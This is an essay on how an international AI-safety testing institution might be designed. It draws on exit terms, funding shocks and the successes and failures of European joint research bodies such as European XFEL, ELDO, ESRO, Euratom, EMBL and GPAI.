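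European XFEL's management report, *Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*, states that Russia's Kurchatov Institute still held 26% of the company's shares at the end of 2024. EU sanctions kept researchers from Russian institutions out of the experiments, but the company held its shareholder meetings as usual and put important decisions to all the shareholders.

The Kurchatov Institute had its 2024 contribution ready but could not deliver it, because Gazprombank, the bank it had always used, came under American sanctions late that year. The company's lawyers advised that the transfer was legal under European law, but by February 2025 nobody had found a safe way to make it. CERN's rules let members excuse a state's failure to pay when the cause is beyond its control. A rule like that is hard to apply here, because Russia did not control the sanctions but did provoke them.

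The laser kept running, and in 2024 it delivered a record number of hours of X-rays and was used by 1,252 people from 27 countries. The company had received 82% of that year's contributions. It wrote down a claim against one shareholder, almost certainly the Russian institute, and this write-down was the main reason its other operating expenses rose by €25.9 million. The company covered the gap from its reserves, and Germany outlined how it could help if the payments did not resume.

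European XFEL had €171 million in cash, more than its 2025 budget of €154.6 million, and expected this to last through 2026. Few new institutions would have reserves this large. Much of XFEL's cash was meant for future improvements, such as better detectors, so using it to replace Russian contributions could delay them.

The company's rules let Russia block the budget and the appointment of directors. Both need the support of at least 77% of the share capital, according to the rules published with the treaty in Germany's law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (*Bekanntmachung des Übereinkommens über den Bau und Betrieb einer Europäischen Freie-Elektronen-Röntgenlaseranlage*, 2014). Russia holds 26%, which leaves the others with 74%. The shareholders approved a budget for 2025, which under these rules required Russia's votes.

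Cancelling a shareholder's shares also needs 77%. German company law might prevent Russia from voting on its own removal, but the Russian government would still be a party to the treaty. Admitting a new shareholder needs 90% and no votes against. Spain has met the payment conditions for joining, but every other shareholder's country must ratify its accession, and the managers could not predict when that would happen.

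Members can first leave the treaty on 31 December 2026, and next at the end of 2031. They must give three years' notice, so a member that wanted to leave in 2026 had to say so by the end of 2023. Before a member leaves, the governments must agree on its share of the dismantling costs and on compensation for losses. A government that refused to agree could greatly delay the exit, although the treaty allows arbitration.

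Russia has not left. A company notice carried by idw, a German science news service, still lists it among 12 signatories. The notice was written after Germany renamed its research ministry in 2025. Germany provides more than half of the money, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

Russia had agreed to pay €178 million, or 17.3% of the construction cost, for FAIR, a particle accelerator being built in Darmstadt. In March 2022 the European shareholders suspended cooperation with Russia (FAIR, 2022). FAIR cancelled Russian contracts for parts and reordered the parts, mainly in Europe. But independent lawyers found no legal grounds to exclude Russia, and Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, remains a shareholder.

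Russia also remains a full member of ITER. European Pravda's *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026) complains that the country has strengthened its role there as a supplier of critical components.

An AI treaty should allow suspension as well as expulsion. Two-thirds of the other members could suspend a state for leaking secrets, misusing tests or attacking another member, or if sanctions made its participation unlawful. A suspended state would lose its votes and its access to sensitive work, and the others would calculate majorities without it. Since a hostile majority could abuse this power, the state should be able to challenge the suspension in arbitration, and the suspension should end after a year unless the members renew it.

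### When the largest payer leaves

The United States has recently left several international bodies. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization (WHO), and it took effect on 22 January 2026. WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave, on condition that it gave a year's notice and paid in full for the current financial year. It left owing about $260 million for 2024 and 2025.

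WHO had to reduce its planned budget for 2026–27 by 21% and set out to cut more than a fifth of its jobs. The other members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%, but this did not make up for the loss.

In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The country is also due to leave UNESCO again on 31 December 2026, three and a half years after it returned. It has stayed in ITER and the Network, so it has not abandoned all international science. But the founders of an AI institution should plan for the possibility that a new president will end an American commitment.

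Suppose an institution has an annual budget of €200 million and the United States pays 40% of it. If the United States stops paying, €120 million remains. Salaries cost €90 million and computing contracts cost €60 million, so the institution would be €30 million short even if it cancelled everything else. A ceiling on each member's contribution would make the gap smaller. The institution could also collect each year's money in advance and keep enough in reserve to pay its staff and suppliers while it cut costs.

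Neither measure would replace access to American models, which the United States could end without leaving the institution or owing it anything. The institution should therefore continue some research on open-weight models, so that its staff still have useful work if it loses access to closed ones.

### What an exit clause could contain

The table sets existing rules and practice beside possible terms for an AI institution.

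| Matter | Existing rule or practice | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum term** | First exit from the XFEL treaty 17 years after signing, then every five years | Four years for a shared computer, one year for other work |
| **Notice** | One to two years at CERN, three at the XFEL | One year |
| **Unpaid commitments** | A member that leaves ITER still owes its full share of construction | A share of contracts signed before notice, up to an agreed limit |
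| **Equipment** | Britain paid for Euratom's inspection equipment on its territory | No refund for shared equipment; lent computers stay until the notice period ends |
| **Staff** | CERN's staff may not take instructions from governments | Employees keep their jobs whatever their nationality; borrowed staff finish their current task if their employer agrees |
| **Data** | The XFEL keeps out Russian institutions' researchers because of sanctions | Access to unreleased models and new test questions ends when the member gives notice |
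| **Secrets** | Existing obligations continue after a member leaves ITER | Confidentiality continues, and the former member deletes its copies |
| **Closure** | Germany pays dismantling costs above twice the XFEL's average annual operating budget | The host pays costs above a fixed limit; recent leavers share any deficit |

Unpaid commitments would probably cause the most arguments about money. If the institution bought €160 million of computers in four equal yearly instalments, and a member that pays 25% left after the second, that member's share of the remaining instalments would be €20 million. CERN's convention does not make clear whether a former member would owe this, so an AI treaty should. A former member that paid could receive computing time in return until the machines wore out, unless security or export rules prevented it.

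Secrets are a harder problem because a departing member's officials will still know them. A former member could promise to delete its copies of test questions, but the other members could not easily check that it had. The institution should assume that those questions are no longer secret and start replacing them as soon as it receives notice. It should also tell any company whose model the departing state has confidential information about, and let the company decide whether to continue.

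A departing member would still vote on the budget during its notice year, because it would still be paying. It should keep receiving warnings about dangerous models after it leaves, since attackers could use a hospital in a former member state to reach hospitals elsewhere. The warnings need not include anything that would help a rival developer.

### Strict or easy terms?

Strict exit terms protect the other members' budgets. A supplier will offer a better price if it expects the buyer to have money in three years, and a scientist is more likely to move abroad for a secure job. No member has left ITER since the treaty took effect, despite long delays and rising costs. Its strict exit terms may have helped, although members also stayed because they wanted the technology.

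CERN's history suggests that an institution can be stable even with easier exit terms. Any member has been able to leave on less than two years' notice since 1961, but Spain is the only one to have left since then, and it later rejoined. Physicists in a country that left would lose their place at a laboratory they could not replace. A country with its own national institute and leading AI developers would lose much less by leaving an AI testing body. Easy exit is therefore riskier for such a body, particularly because the country whose models matter most might also lose the least by leaving.

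But strict terms might keep that country from joining. A parliament will hesitate to commit 17 years of funding to testing a technology that changes every few months. Strict terms are also hard to enforce, as the United States' unpaid contributions to WHO show, and they can keep an unwilling member in the institution, still able to vote.

Even a very small member can delay a treaty if it neither ratifies nor withdraws. The XFEL treaty could not enter into force until every signatory had completed its national approval or dropped out. Greece had promised €4 million of a construction budget capped at €1,082 million. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, Greece was the last signatory outstanding when it withdrew on 17 October 2018. The treaty entered into force on 1 December, nine years after it was signed.

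For an AI institution, short commitments that members pay for in advance are probably better than long ones that it cannot enforce. A state could join for four years, pay its share of the equipment costs at the start, and leave after that with one year's notice. Poorer members would need to pay in instalments, perhaps with a guarantee from a development bank. This would give the institution less security than ITER's terms do on paper, but it would already have the money for its computers if a member decided to leave.

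## Why have some joint research organisations succeeded and others failed?

Exit terms can't hold an institution together for long if its members gain little from it, and members have gained far more from some joint research organisations than from others. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) spent a decade on a rocket that never put a satellite into orbit. The European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which opened in the same year with many of the same members, flew seven satellites.

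### Four measures of success

An organisation can succeed by producing good science, by delivering what it promised on time and within budget, by keeping its members, or by producing results that people use. It can do well on one measure and badly on another. No member has left ITER since its treaty took effect, but the machine is years late. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), a group of laboratories belonging to the European Commission, published much influential work between 1974 and 1985. *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (Guzzetti, 1995) reports that analysts still questioned the JRC's efficiency because of the work's high cost.

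Keeping members is the least informative measure of success, since a government can stay in a useless organisation for years if the fees are low. For an AI testing body, the most important measure is probably whether anyone uses its results, because a test does little good if no developer fixes the flaw it finds and no government acts on the warning.

### Few cases, and mostly physics

Historians have documented perhaps a dozen of these organisations well, and they differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate a cause. ELDO had a weak central office, competing national industries and military secrets, so its failure alone can't show which of these caused it.

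Surviving organisations also get more attention. ESA paid for the research behind Krige and Russo (1994), in *Reflections on Europe in Space*, and the European Commission published Guzzetti's book. Both are frank about failures, but an organisation that closes early cannot commission its own history. *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom* says that business and economic historians have written very little on its subject. Proposals that collapsed before anyone signed a treaty are even harder to study.

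The remaining cases are mostly from physics and space research. The main twentieth-century examples in the history by Rüffin and colleagues are CERN, an astronomical observatory, ESRO and ESRF, all of which needed expensive equipment. AI safety research also needs equipment, but it depends more on scarce specialists and on access to other people's models.

### A rocket built by four countries

Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia created ELDO to build a heavy satellite launcher called Europa. Britain provided the first stage, Blue Streak, a missile it had cancelled as a weapon in 1960 after spending about £60 million. France built the second stage, Germany the third and Italy a test satellite. Belgium and the Netherlands supplied ground equipment to guide and track the rocket, and the early launches took place in Australia.

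In the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), each government kept control of its own part of the rocket and signed the contracts with its own firms. ELDO's central staff could do little more than check the cost estimates. Edoardo Amaldi, CERN's former secretary-general, warned in December 1961 that it would be difficult to match three stages and a satellite made in four countries.

Blue Streak flew successfully in June 1964 and in repeated tests afterwards. The German stage failed on its first flight on top of Blue Streak, in November 1968. In 1971 the stages travelled separately to a new launch site in French Guiana, each with a national team that had written its own monitoring software. The rocket exploded shortly after lift-off. By then ELDO's budget had grown to almost four times the original estimate. The Science Museum Group's *European Launcher Development Organisation*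 records ten launches in all.

Krige and Russo argue that the experts disagreed, so the common explanation that politicians ignored them is too simple. German space scientists opposed the project, but a later panel that included engineers and industrialists unanimously recommended joining. Scientists also had an interest in the outcome, since they feared that a rocket would use up their research money.

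Krige and Russo explain why the governments wanted a weak central office. Britain had a nearly finished rocket and Germany had almost no space industry, so handing Blue Streak to a new central office would have made little sense. A weak office also let work continue while parliaments ratified the treaty. Above all, rockets had military and commercial value, and separate contracts let each country decide how much to tell its partners. But this structure left nobody in charge of the whole rocket.

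Europa might have failed under a single manager too. The American Vanguard rocket, a national project, reached orbit in only three of its eleven attempts in the late 1950s. Europe's next rocket, Ariane, is better evidence that management mattered. Several countries again shared the work and the cost, but France paid the most and its space agency ran the project. Ariane reached orbit on its first flight, in December 1979. Its engineers could also draw on the experience of Europa, so the new management doesn't fully explain Ariane's success.

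The explosions were only one reason ELDO closed. France had decided to lead the development of its own rocket, and the United States had cancelled a joint project to develop a vehicle for moving satellites between orbits, in which ELDO was to build the European part. Britain was also pressing for a single European space agency.

### The sister organisation

ESRO had ten members, including six of ELDO's seven. They paid into a central fund, and ESRO's management placed the contracts. University and national research groups built the scientific instruments with money from their own governments. ESRO's engineers made sure the instruments worked together on a spacecraft built by industry. The scientists had insisted on this division because they feared that a large in-house research staff would dominate the programme.

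ESRO lost its first satellite in 1967, when the American rocket carrying it failed. Over the next five years it put seven into orbit, all on American rockets. Because ESRO did not have to build rockets, its task was easier and less secret than ELDO's. Sweden and Switzerland joined ESRO but refused to join ELDO because they thought building rockets would compromise their neutrality.

The members controlled ESRO's spending tightly. Britain, annoyed by rising costs at CERN, demanded a limit of about $306 million over ESRO's first eight years. Within that total, the council had to agree unanimously on a limit for each three-year period. The managers knew what they could spend, but had to go back to ministers for more.

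ESRO still came close to breaking up. In the mid-1960s French firms won about twice the share of contracts that France's contribution justified, while Spain and Denmark got 30–40% of the share that theirs justified. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970. Italy refused to pay for a pair of satellites that had gone far over budget and that it had little part in building. At the end of 1970, France threatened to withdraw unless everyone accepted the need for a European rocket.

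Ministers settled these disputes with two package deals, in 1971 and 1973. Each country could choose which large projects to support. France led Ariane, and Germany led Spacelab, a laboratory carried on the American space shuttle. Only the science programme was compulsory, because ministers feared that too few countries would otherwise pay for it. ESRO and ELDO then merged into ESA, which opened in 1975. The ESA convention, published in Uradni list RS, gives the director-general authority over all the agency's establishments and responsibility for carrying out its programmes, so ESA had much stronger central management than ELDO.

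The deals kept the members together but changed the organisation's purpose. ESRO's founders had wanted a scientific body, but within two decades science made up only about 10% of the budget.

### Euratom's unwanted reactor

The six founding members of Euratom hoped to build a common nuclear industry. They gave Euratom $215 million for research in its first five years, less than a quarter of what they were spending on similar research at home.

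Euratom abandoned a plan for one new laboratory and took over or built sites in four countries, which together became the Joint Research Centre. The largest was at Ispra in Italy. Some Italian politicians complained that their government was giving Ispra away to foreigners, and France never handed over a planned fifth site at Grenoble. Euratom also struggled to recruit researchers. It offered excellent pay, but many thought national laboratories had a more certain future.

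Ispra's main project was Orgel, a reactor cooled by an organic liquid. Euratom wanted it to become the first in a wholly European line of reactors, and budgeted $57 million for it between 1963 and 1967. But France was developing its own reactors, German firms were working with American designs, and the smaller countries wanted contracts in return for their contributions. Each government could veto important decisions.

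The dispute reached a crisis in May 1965, when Euratom's Commission asked for another $50 million. France complained that Euratom had spread its money over too many projects, Germany wanted industry to take the lead, and Italy and the Benelux countries favoured cheap American reactors. They agreed on only $5.5 million more. Euratom then had to get its spending approved month by month and could not start anything new.

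The compromise moved money from other projects to Orgel. But when Euratom invited industry to Ispra that October, the companies had already chosen other designs. In 1967 Euratom asked for bids to design a prototype and received one, from the firms that had built Orgel's test reactor. Ministers cancelled the project in June 1969, although Guzzetti thinks it was probably technically sound.

The JRC did not get another multi-year programme until 1973. It survived by working on nuclear safety, solar energy and other subjects, but The Scientist's *Joint Centers to Seek Outside Funds* later reported that national programmes had often surpassed Ispra. Today the JRC mainly gives the Commission scientific advice, which is useful but far from the industry its founders had imagined.

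Euratom's fusion research did much better under the same treaty and the same quarrelling governments. Euratom signed contracts with national laboratories in France, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands, paid part of their costs and brought their researchers together regularly. This work led to the JET experiment. Commercial fusion power was decades away, so no government had a national product to protect.

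### A biology laboratory that members wanted

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) had a weaker case at the start than Euratom. A group of scientists proposed it in the early 1960s with CERN as their model, but molecular biology did not need a giant machine, and Britain already had a world-leading laboratory in Cambridge. Governments took more than a decade to agree, and the treaty came into force in 1974 with ten members.

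The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) took on work that national institutes could not easily do. It developed advanced instruments, trained researchers from all its member states and opened branches beside large X-ray and neutron sources in Hamburg and Grenoble. Most of its scientists can stay for no more than nine years, so they take their skills back to national laboratories instead of competing with them for a whole career. Members pay according to national income and agree on funding for several years at a time.

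EMBL has produced excellent results. Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus were working at its main site in Heidelberg when they did their Nobel Prize-winning research on how fruit fly embryos develop. In the early 1980s EMBL created a central database of DNA sequences, which became more valuable as more laboratories contributed to it. A branch near Cambridge now runs that database and another containing over 200 million protein structures predicted by Google DeepMind's AlphaFold.

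EMBL and the JRC both worked in fields where member states had strong laboratories of their own. EMBL mostly supplied those laboratories with tools, data and trained people, while the JRC's Orgel reactor design competed with reactors that members' companies wanted to sell. EMBL also faced no shock like the fall in oil prices that made nuclear power less attractive in the 1960s, so better planning may not explain all of its success.

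### The Global Partnership on AI

Governments have already tried a joint organisation for AI, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). Canada and France led its launch in 2020, with 15 founding members that included the United States, India and the EU. GPAI aimed to connect theory and practice in responsible AI, according to the *Activity Report* (2025) of CEIMIA, a Montreal centre that supports GPAI's experts. The Canadian and Quebec governments funded CEIMIA, and France supported a similar centre in Paris.

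GPAI had no laboratory and no right to examine companies' models. Its experts wrote reports and ran small projects on topics such as data governance and the future of work. In 2023, for example, one group proposed requiring developers to provide a way to detect a model's output before they release the model. Governments could use such ideas but had no duty to respond.

GPAI had grown to 29 members by March 2024, but it overlapped with the OECD, which hosted its secretariat and had its own AI principles and expert groups. GPAI (2024) records that its Executive Council discussed a merger in March and approved it on 26 June. A week later, according to the OECD (2024), the two organisations announced a single partnership of 44 countries under the GPAI name. The partnership has continued to hold events, including a workshop in Tokyo with over 170 experts and officials from 40 countries, described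 in CEIMIA's *April to September 2025 past events*.

The merger was orderly, and GPAI gained members and a more secure home. But when governments decided in 2023 and 2024 that they needed to test frontier models, they set up national institutes and then the Network instead of asking GPAI. Because GPAI mainly produced advice, it offered its members little that they could not get elsewhere.

### What comparative studies conclude

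Researchers have written many histories of joint research organisations but seem not to have tested systematically which conditions lead to success. That would mean scoring many organisations, including failed ones, on the same conditions and comparing their outcomes.

Moskovko and colleagues combined existing histories with a study of EU legislation and a comparison of 20 ERICs. They conclude that European countries almost always join scientific collaborations out of self-interest. National and common interests then conflict in decisions about sites, contributions, purchasing and access. This pattern fits ESRO and Euratom well, but it applies to successes and failures alike, so it can't explain why some organisations succeeded and others failed.

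Moskovko and colleagues also report that several analysts think Europe's laboratories succeeded partly because they had no common legal framework, so founders could design each one for its own scientists and avoid bureaucracy. This is plausible for CERN, but the analysts were explaining successes. ELDO, which failed, was also designed from scratch, and it had a weak centre because its founders designed it to suit the countries involved. Moskovko and colleagues add that without a framework, founders found it hard to avoid repeating earlier mistakes.

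Rüffin and colleagues have the largest sample, but they explain why founders chose a legal form and do not measure how well the facilities performed. Krige and Russo study two organisations in more depth. They worked mainly from government archives, especially British ones, which hold 960 Foreign Office folders on ELDO for 1961 alone. They warn that their sources contain little about engineers and industry, partly because companies rarely open their archives to historians.

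### Five explanations

The table compares five common explanations with the cases. The entries are rough judgements, and other readers of the same histories might judge several of them differently.

| Case | Central technical authority | Task no member can do alone | Low commercial rivalry | Stable money | Trusted host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ELDO**: no satellite in orbit | No | Partly | No | No | Several sites |
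| **ESRO**: seven satellites | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Several sites |
| **JRC's Orgel**: cancelled | Yes | No | No | Until 1965 | Partly |
| **Euratom fusion**: led to JET | Shared | Increasingly | Yes | Mostly | Several sites |
| **EMBL**: lasting scientific success | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| **GPAI**: absorbed by the OECD | Little need for it | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| **CERN**: lasting scientific success | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
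| **ITER**: years late, members kept | Weak until 2015 | Yes | For now | Partly | Yes |

Central technical authority still helps explain the outcomes of projects whose parts have to fit together. ELDO and ITER had trouble without it, and Ariane and ITER did better after a stronger manager took over. This authority doesn't require a powerful legal body. HERA, a particle accelerator in Hamburg, had no joint organisation. Institutes from twelve countries promised parts directly to the German laboratory DESY, which coordinated the design, and Germany paid about 77% of the cost. HERA ran successfully from 1992 to 2007. Central authority is a limited explanation, however, because Ispra could manage the Orgel project well and still have no customers for it.

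A joint research organisation must offer something that its members would find costly or awkward to replace, but this need not be something they couldn't do alone. CERN and ITER do work that no member could do alone. But European scientists could have put their instruments on American satellites instead of ESRO's, and several of EMBL's member countries could do molecular biology at home. France and Britain also each launched a small satellite on a national rocket, in 1965 and 1971, while the joint Europa rocket was still failing. Being hard to replace helps explain why members stay, but it is a weaker explanation of whether the work gets done, as ITER's delays show.

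The best single piece of evidence that low commercial rivalry helps joint research is the contrast between Euratom's work on reactors and its work on fusion. But commercial interests do not always harm joint projects. Governments paid for satellites and rockets largely to help their own industries, and ESA gave them a way to share the contracts. Rivalry seems most dangerous when the joint project competes with something that members already sell or are about to sell.

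Scientific rivalry can also stop a project. In 1958 and 1959, a study group at CERN brought together Europe's fusion researchers. They exchanged reports and tried to avoid duplicating work, but competition between governments and laboratories prevented a joint programme, despite CERN's treaty, host and reputation. Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham.

Stable funding seems to be more a result of agreement among members than a cause of it. Euratom began with a five-year budget and was slow to spend it. It moved to monthly budgets after its members had quarrelled over reactors, although these budgets then made recovery much harder. ESRO's fixed spending limits helped its managers plan, but did not stop Spain, Denmark, Italy and France from threatening the organisation. Stable funding is still essential for work that takes years, and EMBL could hardly have maintained a database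 on yearly donations.

Having a trusted host is the explanation for success with the least evidence for or against it. None of these organisations failed because its host read its secrets or seized its equipment. CERN's Swiss site reassured its members, but EMBL has done well in Germany, and ESA has spread its main sites over several countries. Most of this work was meant for publication, so these cases provide little evidence about hosts that hold other countries' secrets.

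### The conditions that AI meets

AI safety research meets several of these conditions. A laboratory studying how models work does not have to fit together parts built in seven countries, and many of its results would help every developer without giving any of them a product to sell. In this respect it resembles EMBL or Euratom's fusion programme. A joint laboratory that built a European frontier model would be more like Orgel, because France already has Mistral and other members might prefer to buy American models.

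Evaluation needs more central authority than research does. In the Network's first joint test, the model was already public, so three institutes had time to resolve the differences in their scores themselves. A test in the last weeks before a release would need someone who could settle such a disagreement in a day.

Most countries could not easily run a full testing programme themselves, but Britain already does, and the United States has its own centre and most of the leading developers. Those two would need another reason to take part. A joint body could offer tests in more languages than any single institute has the staff to check, and findings that other governments would be more likely to believe. After its dispute with the British institute in September 2026, the US government seems unlikely to value either benefit enough to share access.

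Money should be less of an obstacle for a body that only tests AI models than it was for ESA or ITER, because such a body would cost far less. But governments have not yet promised a joint institution several years of funding, and GPAI lost its independence even though it cost little.

AI evaluation is further from meeting the secrecy condition than any of the others. The closest precedent among these cases is ELDO, whose members protected their secrets by keeping control of their own parts of the rocket. AI companies and their home governments could likewise run the sensitive tests themselves and send the joint institution only the results. The institution would then depend on information it could not check, much as ELDO's staff depended on cost estimates from firms they had not hired.
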